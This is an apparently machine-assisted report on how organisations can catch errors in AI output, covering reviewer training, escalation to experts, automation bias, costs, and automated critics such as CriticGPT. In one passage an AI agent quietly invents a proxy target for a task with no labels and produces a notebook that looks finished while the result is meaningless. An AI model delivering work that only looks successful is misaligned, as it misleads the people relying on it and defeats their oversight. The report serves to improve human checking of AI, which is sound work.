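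Telling people to be suspicious of AI seems to be a poor substitute for showing them how to check its output. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two image-classification experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau steadily lowered the quality of an AI's advice. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. Warnings can change what people plan to do, though. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned 592 Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. Those who saw the materials were less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions. That is useful for public health, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong answer.

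In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) taught 185 second-year medical students about AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, which suggests that they knew the AI had influenced them but not whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown.

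### Teaching the subject

The most careful experiments on teaching novices a subject come from a hospital in China. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 master's students in medicine with no experience of reading scans learned to judge whether a lung nodule was cancerous. They all attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half of the workshops, the instructor also showed a diagnostic AI's conclusion about each case, including its estimated probability of cancer. Each student then judged 30 scans, half of them cancerous, with or without the AI's help.

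Every student had the lecture and a workshop, so these experiments show what adding the AI's analysis to a lesson does, not how teaching compares with no teaching. Among students who judged the scans alone, those whose workshop had included the analysis were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the others. Their catch rate, the share of cancers they found, was about five points lower than the others' 79%, though the confidence interval for that difference just reaches zero. Since half the scans showed cancer, these figures imply a false alarm rate of roughly 32%, compared with 43% for the others. The students taught with the analysis were more cautious about calling a nodule cancerous, and slightly better at telling cancerous nodules from benign ones.

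The students who had the AI's help during the test are more relevant to checking AI output. The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Students from the ordinary workshop rejected its wrong verdicts 67% of the time and students from the AI workshop 65%, which is no real difference. But students from the AI workshop wrongly rejected only 16% of its correct verdicts, compared with 23% for the ordinary workshop. Training with the AI therefore made students more accurate when they had its help (81% against 75%), but no better at catching its mistakes. The AI alone would have scored 83%, so on average students with its help did not outperform it.

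Novices with the same training also tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers simulated panels of three students who decide by majority. Panels from the AI workshop who judged scans alone were right 73% of the time, but would have reached 80% if their errors had been independent. A company that sends every report to two graduates of the same course shouldn't expect the second reader to catch most of what the first missed.

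*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gives limited evidence on how much more subject knowledge would help. It compared tutors with crowd workers on questions about tutoring for which the AI had supplied a wrong label. The tutors got 66% of them wrong and the crowd workers 75.5%, so years of relevant experience lowered the error rate by about ten percentage points. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience also protects radiologists only partly, and even veterans misread mammograms after a wrong computer suggestion.

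### What experts missed in a 30-minute task

Ma and colleagues observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will quit, and could have an AI agent do as much of the work as they liked. The data did not record who had quit, as stated in the instructions.

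Left to itself, the agent produces a worthless solution to this problem. It invents a stand-in for quitting from the other columns, for example by marking people with long hours and few contacts as having left, and then trains a model to predict the stand-in from those same columns. The model scores about 90% because it only has to relearn the agent's made-up rule. The notebook looks finished and has no visible errors.

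Fifteen people submitted a notebook with a working model. Four of the six experts' notebooks and seven of the nine novices' had this flaw, and none of those 11 people noticed it. The experts understood their own work better, answering 51% of questions about it correctly against 22% for the novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the low scorers had left nearly everything to the agent.

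Each participant also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. Most of the mistakes that could be seen by reading the text were caught by more than half of the group. Almost nobody caught mistakes that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, the results showed a correlation of about −0.005, which is effectively zero, but the text beside it explained what a negative relationship would mean. All 20 participants missed this mistake.

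This study was small, relied on self-rated expertise and didn't train anybody, and Ma and colleagues treat its results as hypotheses. But it casts doubt on the idea that an afternoon of subject instruction could make an office worker a safe reviewer, since most of these experts had years of it and still couldn't spot a fundamental error in their own work. A company could more plausibly teach people, through practice, to compare a sentence with the number beside it. One novice spent the whole session asking the agent good questions about the concepts but couldn't recall the specifics afterwards, so reviewers may not pick up much knowledge just by working alongside an AI.

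### Practice with the right answers

Practice seems to work only when people find out whether they were right. Jones and colleagues had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the good one 38%.

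So reviewers who check AI work for months without hearing about their misses may learn nothing about how reliable it is. Even with feedback, the people in these experiments learned whether to trust the adviser but showed little sign of getting better at telling a true argument from a false one. If an AI is always wrong, ignoring it is enough. But a company's AI might be right 95% of the time, and feedback on ordinary work would mostly teach reviewers to accept everything, which would usually be correct but would let important errors through. That is a reason to practise on a set of examples with many more errors than usual. The medical-image workers in the study by Epping and colleagues missed less after such practice, though they also raised more false alarms.

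In a cleaner test of learning to discriminate, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to get immediate feedback or none as they picked the human-written text from each of 17 pairs of short texts. The people with feedback became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy. Those without feedback made the most errors when they felt surest. An earlier study that the paper describes tried several kinds of brief instruction, and only training with examples had a statistically significant effect. Spotting AI style is a different skill from spotting a false claim, since an AI's false sentences have the same style as its true ones. The improvement in how well confidence matched accuracy may carry over better, because a reviewer who knows when they're guessing can pass the item to an expert.

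The largest gain in any of these experiments came from practice. In a second experiment with 240 new students, He, Li and colleagues showed one group the AI's analysis for the first 15 scans and then took it away. On the last 15 scans, these students were right 88% of the time, against 78% for students who had never seen the analysis, and they found ten percentage points more of the cancers. The AI's verdicts served as a rough answer key, which they can't do when the AI itself is under review. The experiment also covered only one kind of nodule and tested students right after they practiced.

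### How long the gains last and what they cost

The longest gap between training and testing in these comparisons was two days, in the French classroom study. The others tested people during training or soon after it, so a company can't tell from these results whether training once a year is enough.

The closest evidence on effects over several weeks is about AI assistance rather than training. An MIT study, summarised in AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were real. With an AI assistant, they were 21% more likely to be right. By the fourth week, their performance on new images without the assistant had dropped by 15.3%. The MIT Media Lab suggests that systems that structure people's reasoning may be better for learning than systems that give answers.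 If the drop in performance carries over to document review, reviewers who rely on an automated critic every day could lose some of what they learned in training.

None of these studies reports a cost per reviewer, but most of the cost is the reviewers' time. At the hypothetical company that checks 10,000 items a month, that time costs $3 for five minutes, or $36 an hour. A two-hour workshop would therefore cost $72 a person, and a 20-hour course would cost $720 a person, or $14,400 if 20 people share the work. These figures don't include the trainer's pay. Practice on ten types of error would cost about $210 a person, plus the cost of writing 70 believable errors.

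Whether the course is worth its cost depends on how large the gain is and how long it lasts. A ten-point rise in the catch rate, as in the earlier example, saves the company $20,000 a month at $400 an error. Even if that gain halves every month, the course saves about $29,000 in total, more than its $14,400 cost. A two-point gain that fades just as fast saves under $6,000, which would cover the two-hour workshop but not the course. So a company that doesn't know whether training works should start with something short and measure the effect.

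### How to tell that a training programme is failing

The most common sign that training hasn't improved reviewing is probably a rise in test scores with no rise in the catch rate on planted errors. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a workforce course in which trainees did significantly better on the quizzes after each unit but didn't significantly improve on two broader tests of AI literacy. The broader tests didn't use planted errors either, but the results show that quiz gains can be a poor predictor of other skills. Feedback forms are even less reliable than quizzes. The Estonian students said they understood better how ChatGPT works and how to use it, and then rejected more of its correct answers. The French pupils' self-ratings had no correlation with the quality of their work. Seven of the 12 novices whom Ma and colleagues watched left more to the AI than they had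 said they would.

The company should measure the catch rate before and after the course, using the several hundred planted errors needed to detect a ten-point change. It should also train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers first and the rest a few months later. Otherwise, a new AI model or an easier batch of reports could raise the catch rate in the same month as the course, and the company would wrongly attribute the gain to the training. Staggering the course costs almost nothing extra, and it would make this a better trial than any described here.

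Another sign that training hasn't worked is that reviewers reject more sound items along with more errors. Suppose reviewers start where the teaching experts in the EduPanel study were, catching 44% of errors and marking 10% of sound items as wrong. After a course they catch 55% and mark 16% as wrong. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they tell errors from sound items, is 1.13 before and 1.12 after, so they have only become quicker to object. On 10,000 items with 500 errors, they would catch 55 more errors and raise 570 more false alarms. That may still be a good trade if a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, but a one-line instruction to flag anything doubtful might have done the same without a course.

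This kind of shift is common when people work with AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting the advice. People overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice with one design, and 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice with another. The designs changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. A report on the course therefore needs to give the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

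Gains can also fade, and a company will see this only if it keeps planting errors after the course ends. The new errors have to be as hard as the old ones, and reviewers mustn't have learned to recognise them. One bad month means little with only 100 planted errors, so it's better to compare whole quarters. If the gain is gone after a quarter, the company can repeat the practice every quarter. If it's gone after two weeks, training is a running cost of review, like wages, and the company should compare that cost with the cost of an expert or a critic.

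## When to send work to domain experts

A short course can't teach an office worker enough heating engineering to recognise every false claim about heat pumps, so some claims have to go to an engineer. Experts also miss many errors, and how many they find depends on what the company sends them, how much time they have and whether they have already seen the AI's answer.

### How escalation works

A person or a rule can escalate an item to an expert. An office worker may flag the sentence claiming full efficiency at −20 °C because they are unsure about it, or a routing rule may send the engineer every figure that determines equipment size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, recommends fixed rules for anything a company can define exactly.

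The engineer then needs something specific to check, such as the doubtful sentence with the table from the field trial, the office worker's question and a note that the company will use the figure to order its electricity supply. The engineer can work much faster from these than from a sixty-page report with a request to look it over.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from medicine. An AI system interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. Every case goes to an experienced primary care physician, who gets a structured note, the full transcript and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either signs off or asks for a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, this review took physicians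 less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. The researchers caution that the simulation doesn't replicate existing clinical practice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that experts give their own judgment, or answer a question about the specific claim, before they see the AI's recommendation. The engineer could write down the efficiency they expect at −20 °C before reading the sentence.

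The check may take ten minutes, but the item also has to wait its turn. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as a queue with a given number of experts. In the earlier cost example, the critic flagged 1,250 items a month for experts. At ten minutes each, that is 208 hours of work, more than the roughly 167 hours a full-time expert has in a month. The backlog would keep growing with one expert, but two would keep the average wait to about six minutes if flags arrive at random through the working day. *SARC* also compares the wait with the time in which the company can still undo the action. For example, if the company signs the equipment order on Friday, an answer on Monday is too late.

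Finally, somebody has to act on the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that escalation without a named owner can't end in a verdict that anyone is accountable for. Here the owner could be the manager who signs the order. That manager would correct the sentence and recalculate the electricity supply. The office worker should also hear the answer.

### The errors that nobody escalates

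This procedure misses sentences that the office worker finds convincing. As Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* puts it, "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review." The film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues is consistent with this, since people with an AI model rarely declined to answer a question.

The loss can be large. Suppose the office worker escalates 20% of the false sentences and the engineer catches 90% of those. Together they catch 18% of the false sentences. A perfect engineer would raise that to only 20%, but if the office worker escalated half of the false sentences, the original engineer would catch 45%.

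Asking reviewers how confident they are probably won't fix this. Even the PhD-level specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues reported high confidence while getting about four in ten test claims wrong. A rule like the one Vedadi and colleagues used avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything. But it takes more of the expert's time, since the expert also sees many sound items, and it covers only the kinds of error someone anticipated.

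The company can at least estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. Suppose office workers pass 8,750 items in a month, and the engineer checks 100 of them at random and finds three errors. The best estimate is that the workers missed about 260 errors, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 50 to 750.

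### What specialists catch alone

Even an item that reaches an expert may come back with the wrong answer. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, gives a formula for this:

overall reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted items + share escalated × share of those that reviewers resolve correctly

Suppose a company accepts 90% of the AI's output without review, 98% of which is right, and sends the rest to experts. If the experts resolve 90% of those items correctly, overall reliability is 97.2%. If they resolve only 60% correctly, it is 94.2%. In that second case, if the AI was already right on 70% of the items sent to experts, the company would have done better to accept them without review, which would have given 95.2%.

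The DeepFact study by Huang and colleagues suggests that 60% is plausible. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their area. Each wrote six research questions for AI systems to write reports on, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims per report, mostly important or risky ones. Of the 143 hidden test claims, 120 were false.

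Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Marking every claim false would have scored 84%, but would have rejected all the true ones. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly. These figures are rough because there seem to have been only five specialists, each reviewing three of the 15 reports.

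### What changes when experts judge a dispute

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialist's job to comparing two arguments. An AI verifier checked the same claims and submitted its evidence when its verdict differed from the recorded one. The specialist accepted the change only if the verifier's argument was stronger than the one for the recorded verdict. The researchers repeated this with two better verifiers.

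| Round | What the specialists did | Test claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checked claims alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Judged disputes raised by the first verifier | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Judged disputes raised by a better verifier | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Judged disputes raised by the best verifier | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

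The round 1 verdicts are encouraging. On 40 test claims, the specialists were initially wrong and the verifier was right, and the specialists switched on 32 of them. On another 23, the specialists were right and the verifier was wrong, and the specialists kept their correct answer on 19. Together they were right on 80.4% of the claims, compared with 73% for the verifier alone and 61% for the specialists alone. But on 16 claims both were wrong, and all 16 stayed wrong because there was no dispute for the specialists to judge.

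The 90.9% therefore describes specialists who had three AI verifiers searching for evidence for them. It doesn't mean that experts working alone would reach 91% with more time or better pay. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity, because the specialists reviewed the same claims repeatedly and no comparison group did so without a verifier. Still, a 20-point gain in one round, in about a third of the time the first pass took, suggests that experts are much better at settling a specific dispute than at searching a long report for mistakes.

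Specialists may not need to judge every dispute. In a simulation based on the recorded answers, Huang and colleagues had them settle only a random share of the disputes in each round. Final accuracy was 89.5% when they settled three quarters of the disputes and 76.2% when they settled one quarter.

A company could copy this by having an automated critic raise the disputes and sending the engineer each disputed sentence with the evidence on both sides. The company also has to pick the right expert. In a pilot, specialists in training language models by trial and error were slower and less accurate on reports about language models that look up documents, and vice versa. Professors often paid less attention to fine detail than PhD students. Adding a second reviewer helped less than one would hope, because a reviewer from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first.

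### Experts who defer to the AI

The specialists in the DeepFact study committed to a verdict before they saw any AI's opinion. In most workplaces the expert sees the AI's answer first, and the evidence on that arrangement is less reassuring.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

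When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The list showed the teachers the right answer, so they didn't lack knowledge. They deferred to the AI, and to colleagues too, since even with the human label they corrected only a little over half of a three-point error. The extra deference to AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the researchers urge caution in comparing these subgroups. The results also suggest that teachers left harsh marks in place partly because they thought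 the AI was competent. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the team is now developing a course that shows teachers where their judgment is likely to go wrong.

The drop was much bigger in an earlier study of mammograms, published in May 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

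| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists also never read the same images without a suggestion, so if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, part of the drop in accuracy was not caused by the AI. The study's age matters less than usual because no real AI made the suggestions, although radiologists may trust such systems more or less now than they did then.

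Other studies of medical images disagree about how well experience protects readers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as normal without the AI's marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal either way. Findings that the AI misses may be more dangerous than those it marks falsely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers ordinarily but 39% when the AI had failed to mark them. Eye tracking showed that the readers spent less time looking.

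### Experts who redo the whole job

Some experts go to the other extreme and repeat the AI's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people, from undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, who had graded student work in computer science or psychology. An AI system had already marked 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its marking, or about 15 seconds an answer.

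Most of the graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some said it felt like extra work. On reflection, they thought it made more sense to check only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those where a harsh mark would make a student fail. Some also chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors.

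The participants then designed a better screen for the task. Their designs sorted answers by the AI's confidence, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer because it invites people to regrade everything. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so these designs are informed suggestions.

A company can do this and still have experts judge before they see the AI's answer, if the expert independently judges a few chosen items and skips the rest. For the heat-pump report, that might mean judging ten of the 300 claims, all of them figures that affect equipment size.

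### What expert review costs

The broadest estimate of what expert review costs comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review one piece of AI work, which cost $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task from scratch. The real cost of review is probably higher, because these figures use median wages and *GDPval* notes that its experts were unusually experienced.

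If an expert reviews the AI's work and redoes it when it isn't good enough, this is cheaper than doing the task by hand only when the AI succeeds more than about 24% of the time. That threshold is the cost of a review ($86) divided by the cost of doing the task by hand ($361). GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, so using it raised the cost. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time, which lowered the cost by about 15%. Current models are much better, so review now makes up a larger share of the cost. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that with reviews this long, GPT-5 could make these tasks at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake.

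An $86 review takes 109 minutes, or 22 seconds a claim for a report with 300 claims. Careful checking takes far longer. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim across all rounds, and paid outside experts about $30 an hour. At those rates, checking all 300 claims in the heat-pump report would take 127 hours and cost about $3,800, and the company would need experts in tariffs, tax and planning law as well as an engineer. The engineer could check only the ten figures that determine the size of equipment in about four hours.

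Experts can be scarce as well as expensive. Only a few people may know the latest work on a narrow research topic. In medicine, specialists' time is scarce, and careful use of AI can reduce how much of it is needed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 women. With AI support, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower than under the standard practice of reading every scan twice, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die with AI-supported screening.

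### When the price is worth paying

The cost formula also works for a single review. Suppose 26% of reports contain a false claim, as in the earlier calculation, and an $86 review catches 44% of them, as experts did in the EduPanel study. The review pays for itself if an error costs more than about $750. Undersizing an office building's electricity supply would cost far more, while an error in a background paragraph might cost nothing.

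The comparison should also include cheaper options. If an office worker with the trial report and a checklist would find the false sentence, the engineer adds little. Engineers help more when checking a claim against its source would not reveal the problem, because the source is wrong or the report omits something important, such as the extra electricity that heat pumps use to defrost.

Checking stops paying once errors are rare enough, as the cost example showed. *Counting the Bandages* derives a threshold from a simple model of a person who searches for an error. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above

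time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

with everything measured in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is 0.85%. With an expert who needs 25 minutes, it rises to about 4%. A company shouldn't assume that its AI is below such a threshold, though. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 0.85%, it would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors at all.

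People may even make a reliable AI's answers worse. An interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone because they gave its estimate too little weight. The teachers made the opposite mistake with harsh marks, so a company can't predict from general principles whether its experts will trust the AI too much or too little.

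### How expert review fails

Failing expert review can look much like effective review from the outside. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving items at the usual rate, but approve or reject them in batches with little examination or judge them by the submitter's reputation. A manager who tracks only the number of completed reviews will see nothing wrong.

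Faster work can be a bad sign too. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment in which consultants used an AI model on a task it handled badly. They finished sooner than consultants without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Planted errors are the best way to detect this, and the studies above suggest which kinds to plant and where. Some should make the AI's answer too harsh and others too lenient, since the teachers treated the two differently. Some should be omissions, because readers of scans did badly on cancers the AI had failed to mark. Some should come late in long reports, because the checkers in the pilot by Huang and colleagues lost focus as they went on. If experts catch errors on the first ten pages but miss them on the last ten, the company should send shorter extracts.

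Without such tests, a company may learn about the failures from outsiders. Lawyers are experts in checking legal citations, but many have filed documents that cite cases an AI invented. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Charlotin, a researcher who tracks the resulting court rulings, counts about 350 to 400 a quarter. Those errors are fairly easy to count because court proceedings are public and judges punish false claims. When an engineer approves a wrong efficiency figure, there is no public ruling, and the company may not discover the error until the weather turns very cold.

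## When to use an automated critic

When engineers are too scarce or expensive to check everything, a company can use an automated critic. How well that works depends on what the critic can look at, how readily it flags a possible problem, and who acts on its comments.

### How a critic works

Most critics are language models that work from written instructions. The critic might get the heat-pump report, the manager's request, the source documents and a list of mistakes from past reports. It returns comments, each attached to a passage. A good comment on the false sentence would quote it beside the efficiency figures from the trial's table.

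A strong model can do this from instructions alone, but developers can also train one for the job. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe an early example from OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and explained each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries.
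2. Models wrote several critiques of each piece of code. The contractors rated these for whether they caught the inserted bug, whether they invented others, and how helpful they were overall.
3. The researchers trained another model to predict the overall ratings.
4. They trained the critic to write critiques that this second model rated highly.

Someone reading a critique of unfamiliar code often can't tell whether its claims are true or what it left out. If they know about a bug inserted into the code, they can at least check whether the critique found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

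Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% of cases on code with inserted bugs. The critics also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about fifty minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower catch rate mostly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

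The critics also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from the critic's comments, and kept, deleted or added to them, found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. So the person was useful mainly for removing bad comments.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The critic was a good guide to which answers to recheck, even though about three quarters of its reports were wrong or about minor problems.

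### How many comments a critic should make

A critic can catch more errors by reporting weaker suspicions, but then more of its reports are false. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a single number. Their system wrote 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would help people most.

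Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for choosing. They built the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and they want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value of a comment = p × S − V − (1 − p) × D

A comment is worth making when p is above (V + D) ÷ (S + D), where p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the loss it prevents, V is the cost of checking it, and D is the damage from a false alarm.

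Suppose an engineer's check costs $20, and each false alarm does $30 of further damage because people take later flags less seriously. If the error would cost $400, the critic should flag it whenever the flag is at least 12% likely to be right. If the error would cost $50, the threshold rises to 63%. A typo that costs $10 isn't worth flagging even if the flag is certain to be right. In the earlier cost example, 24% of the critic's flags were right. That average is above the 12% threshold, but the weakest flags might fall below it.

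OpenAI prioritized precision, the share of comments that are right, over the catch rate. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. OpenAI reports that engineers at the software company Datadog ignored earlier AI review tools because the suggestions were too shallow or too noisy. That account promotes OpenAI's own product, but the engineers' complaint is plausible.

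Automated checks that help train a code-writing model should catch as many problems as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because those false alarms don't interrupt anybody. By the same reasoning, a company can set a lower threshold for flagging problems when a critic's flags go to a paid checker than when its comments go straight to busy authors.

Extra computing can also help. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of computing and counted how many known bugs it found. With a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs, and more computing mostly reduced false alarms. The test only included bugs that people had already confirmed, so any new bugs the reviewer found didn't count.

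An automated critic sometimes has a low catch rate because its instructions limit how many criticisms it can make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes a benchmark that compares AI criticisms of 78 scientific papers with the sound, important criticisms that human reviewers made. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the human points. With a limit of fifteen, it raised 42%, and the share of its criticisms that were correct, important and well supported stayed at about 95%. An AI model marked the criticisms, but it had agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other.

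### What the critic can see

Earlier automated code reviewers usually saw only the lines that a change added or removed. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only these lines, it found many important problems but raised a lot of false alarms. When they also let it read all the project's code and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

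The same is probably true of the heat-pump report. A critic that sees only the sixty pages might flag the false sentence because heat pumps generally lose efficiency in the cold. But it couldn't determine what happened in this trial, and it might flag a true sentence about an unusually good pump for the same reason. With the trial report, it can determine whether each sentence is true.

Some of the information a critic needs isn't in any file. Trębacz and colleagues note that a code reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. Similarly, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists made 260 comments on weaknesses in the AI reviews, 54 of them about the AI not knowing a field's norms. In one case, an AI reviewer faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to repeat the analysis. The expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this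 information internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. A company could reduce such mistakes by writing the conventions it can think of into the critic's instructions.

Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers that said something was missing when the paper contained it. One AI reviewer criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the study described that correction in an equation and seven lines of text. The researchers think the AI reviewers lost information when they had to summarise long material to fit their working memory. A company can cheaply catch many of these false alarms by running a separate search for whatever the critic says is missing.

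AI reviewers did checks that people skip, such as comparing the code submitted with a paper to its text. One expert said they don't do this regularly because it takes too long.

### How often the comments are right

OpenAI's automated reviewer now checks every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% for human-written code.

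Acceptance rates and thumbs-up ratings are hard to interpret. An author can ignore a correct comment, or obey a wrong one to get the change approved. People who react may differ from people who don't. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, warns that these measures can make an automated code reviewer look more useful than it is. DoorDash tests its own reviewer by replaying past pull requests and checking whether the reviewer raises real problems that people would act on.

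Authors can mistake correct comments for wrong ones too. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right.

OpenAI's figures come from late 2025. Other company accounts cover speed and popularity more than accuracy, and neither figure below is a catch rate. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run its reviewer automatically on every pull request. OpenAI's *How Ramp engineers accelerate code review with Codex* (2026) reports that engineers at the finance company Ramp get substantive feedback in minutes instead of hours.

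The study of AI paper reviewers is more informative because experts judged each criticism separately. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers was correct, important, and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
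| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their criticisms were worthwhile. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

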